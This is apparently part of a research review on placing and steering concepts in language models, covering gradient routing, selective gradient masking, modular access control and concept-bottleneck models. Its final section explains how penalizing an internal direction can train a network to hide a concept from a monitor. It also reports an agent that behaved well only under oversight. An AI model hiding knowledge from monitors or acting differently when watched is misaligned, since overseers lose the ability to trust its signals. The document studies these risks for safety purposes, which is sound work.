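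Suppose "green" is the concept's only word and has a probability of 0.2, and a step along v raises its score by 1 point while the other scores stay the same. The effect is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16, where the last factor is the correlation. In a sentence where "green" has a probability of 0.01, the effect of the same step is only about 0.01. If the step lowers the score of "green" instead, the correlation is −1 and "green" becomes less likely.

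Shafran and Geva computed the most effective direction for each of 50 concepts in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, a concept's directions in different texts were almost at right angles. They became more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. When the researchers applied a direction from one text to another, it achieved at most about 40 per cent of the alignment of the second text's own best direction, and less than 10 per cent in early layers.

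The effect also varies within a text. Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at different positions in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The output was more than three times as sensitive to changes at the last position as at earlier ones, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The direction therefore promoted the answer "green" 3.2 times more when added at that word than at the last position.

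These results concern how best to promote a concept's words, not where the model stores the concept. A model could store "green" along one fixed direction and still use it differently in every sentence. An anchor would then detect the concept reliably but not steer the model reliably. Fixed directions can still help with steering, since difference-of-means directions moved the output 90 per cent more than random ones. Training with an anchor might also teach later layers to respond to v more consistently, but the anchor term doesn't require this, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

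### Choosing which weights learn

Gradient routing fixes a concept's place by a different means and already works in language models. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which data. Ordinarily, every training example sends gradients back through the whole network. With gradient routing, the designer blocks the gradients of labelled examples everywhere except in a chosen region. For a layer's output a and a mask m, the layer passes on

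x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where "stop" keeps the value but blocks its gradient. The value of x is always a, so the mask affects what the network learns from an example without changing the prediction for it.

A network with two weights shows the effect. It multiplies an input of 1 by each weight, w₁ and w₂, and adds the results. Both weights start at 0.2, so the output is 0.4, while the correct output is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.5. An unlabelled example updates both weights equally, while a labelled one updates only w₁.

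| Training | Final w₁ | Final w₂ | Output after deleting w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unlabelled step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Labelled steps until the error is gone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One labelled step, then one unlabelled step | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the second row, deleting w₁ removes everything the network learned. Further unlabelled copies of the example would change nothing, because no error remains for w₂ to correct. In the third row, a single labelled step halves what w₂ learns. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once labelled examples have built up a concept in the chosen region, that region also helps to predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct by learning the concept.

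The experiment closest to anchoring used a 20-layer transformer with 303 million parameters. The first coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 was reserved for California. During training, wherever the next token was "California", gradients were blocked in all the other coordinates of those layers. The labels came from the text itself, so no annotation was needed.

After training, the first axis was closest to the vector that the model uses to score "California" as a possible next token. The next closest vectors were for two variants of the word, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento. Adding a single number to the coordinate steered the model toward text about California. A designer can therefore choose a coordinate in a transformer before training and have the model represent a related concept there.

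The ranking also suggests that the coordinate represents something broader than California. Cloud and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the concept extended beyond the labelled word. But zeroing the coordinate might damage the concept of Oregon too, much as removing red damages orange. Neither the ranking nor the steered text shows whether other coordinates carry information about California.

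### Removing a subject when labels are missing

Most work on gradient routing reserves weights for a subject so that a developer can delete those weights later. The usual alternative is data filtering, which keeps texts about the subject out of training. Filtering fails when labels are missing, because every unlabelled text about the subject gets through.

Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with routing in a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, where the subject to remove was forests and trees. When every story about the subject had a label, filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the subject than filtering, but the model became worse at the remaining stories in proportion to the amount of text routed.

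They then tried to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model by routing 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. After deleting the units, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on general web text, then tried to restore virology by retraining the model on two examples. The table shows the increase in loss, the average negative log probability the model gives the correct next token.

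| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The second row shows that the effect reached beyond the labelled words. However, deletion at first harmed performance on general text more than on biology, so the removal became selective only after the repair. The final increase of 0.182 means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for general text. This difference is modest. Using two examples is also a weak attempt to restore the subject.

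*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks the gradients of activations, which also changes the updates in earlier layers. The variant computes all gradients normally. For texts labelled as about the subject, it then sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero just before the update. For texts labelled as unrelated, it switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled texts train the whole network.

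To test how well this tolerates missing labels, they removed Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the rest of the network, compared with 100 per cent, by definition, under filtering. For this method, the share stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, though even the largest was tiny.

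Shilov and colleagues also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained the model on biology until it matched a model that had never had that knowledge removed.

| Method | Retraining steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| Removal after training (RMU) | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
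| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Masking was therefore as hard to reverse as the stricter filter, but did not discard the neighbouring subjects. It needed 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on general text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the newest version, which gives each subject its own small module beside the main network. A developer can switch these modules on and off for different users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues measure how much of a subject remains as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on that subject. With half the labels missing, this share was 60 per cent after they removed the module and 85 per cent with filtering. With complete labels, the method's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

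The figure of 60 per cent is still far from zero, partly because general language skills help predict text on any subject. Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they do not know whether the separation persists after the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

A method that tolerates missing labels may still need many of them. In the Wikipedia experiment, a classifier labelled every article it recognized as biology, and these articles made up 3.7 per cent of the training tokens. The red label appeared on less than 0.1 per cent of the colour samples. Automatic labelling makes the larger share practical, but these results don't show that a handful of labelled passages could fix a concept's location in a language model.

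Except in the California experiment, these methods reserve weights without constraining the representation. A reserved module can be deleted, and its activity may show when the model uses a subject, but it doesn't give the subject a known direction. Anchoring could supply that direction, while routing would stop training on labelled passages from creating a second copy of the concept outside its anchored coordinate, which the anchor term cannot do by itself.

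### Language models with a concept layer

Researchers have also built concept bottleneck models for language. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that generates text and classifies data sets of over 500,000 samples. An earlier text classifier of this kind had to query GPT-4 about every sample, which limited it to 250 samples per data set. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), many of the systems that followed in 2025 still use a fixed list of concepts or a single concept stage near the output.

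The largest example is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts between the transformer and the output. In simplified form, the layer replaces the transformer's final vector with

h = Σ aᵢcᵢ + u,

where cᵢ is the direction of concept i, aᵢ is its strength, and u holds whatever the named concepts don't cover. A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's output vector, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus a remainder. If "biology" contributes 1.8 to the score of "cell", "medicine" contributes 0.2 and u contributes 0.5, the score is 2.5. Setting biology's strength to zero lowers it to 0.7.

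The concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In a series of smaller models, the penalty for adding the layer stayed roughly constant as computation increased a thousandfold, and Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improved by their measures. These are the developer's own measurements, but they are the best evidence so far that a language model can be trained with named concepts built in and remain useful.

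Steerling-8B doesn't solve the problem of anchoring with few labels, because its training data needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens, which another model supplied. Its concept layer also comes after the transformer, so the earlier layers can still represent biology anywhere. The remainder u can also carry information about a named concept. If part of the 0.5 in the example comes from biology, setting biology's strength to zero doesn't remove that part.

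Some designs train against this last problem. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bottleneck with an extra unnamed channel and adversarial training to remove concept information from it. In adversarial training, a second network is typically trained to detect the concept in the channel, while the model learns to make that detection fail. The model can do this by removing the information or by encoding it in a form the second network cannot read.

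### Whether the training encourages concealment

That second outcome is why people object to using a network's internal representations as a training signal. If a developer monitors a direction for signs of dangerous knowledge, and training penalizes activity along it, the loss can fall because the knowledge has moved elsewhere in the network. The monitor will then wrongly indicate that the model is safe.

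*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* replies that anchoring only influences where the network represents a concept. This is true of the anchor term but less true of the repulsion terms, because Fraser and Wielopolski apply them to every sample, including examples of the concept itself.

The anti-anchor term does not affect the concept, but the anti-subspace term also pushes it away from its own target. Suppose an unlabelled passage about biology has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the biology anchor. The anti-subspace penalty is then 0.6² = 0.36 times the term's weight, and the network can reduce it to zero by representing biology in other coordinates. The reply is literally correct, because the term never penalizes having the concept, but the objection is that the term rewards moving the concept out of the monitored location.

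In the colour autoencoder, the anchor overcomes this pressure because labelled and unlabelled reds are the same colours, so the network cannot map them to different places. Passages labelled by their source can differ from unlabelled passages on the same topic. If all the labelled biology comes from textbooks, the network could reduce both losses by placing textbook biology along v and biology from web forums elsewhere. A monitor could then pass a test on textbooks but miss biology from forums.

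Cloud and colleagues observed a related problem in a small game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a diamond and penalized it for reaching a ghost, but the reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek it out when it was nearby and unmonitored. The parallel is loose because the training signal was a reward for behaviour, but the result shows that a network can learn to treat labelled and unlabelled cases differently when it can distinguish them.

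The schedule in the colour experiments reduces the risk somewhat, because the anti-subspace weight reaches zero before training ends. A safer design would apply repulsion only to passages that a classifier confidently marks as unrelated to the concept, much as Shilov and colleagues switch off their reserved weights only for text labelled as unrelated. This needs more labels, but they can be generated automatically.

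Researchers could test this concern by training two anchored transformers on biology labels from textbooks only, one with repulsion on every passage and one without. They would then remove the component along v from each model's representations and use a classifier to try to detect biology in forum posts. If the classifier succeeded more often on the model with repulsion, the repulsion terms would have moved information about biology out of the direction that a monitor reads.
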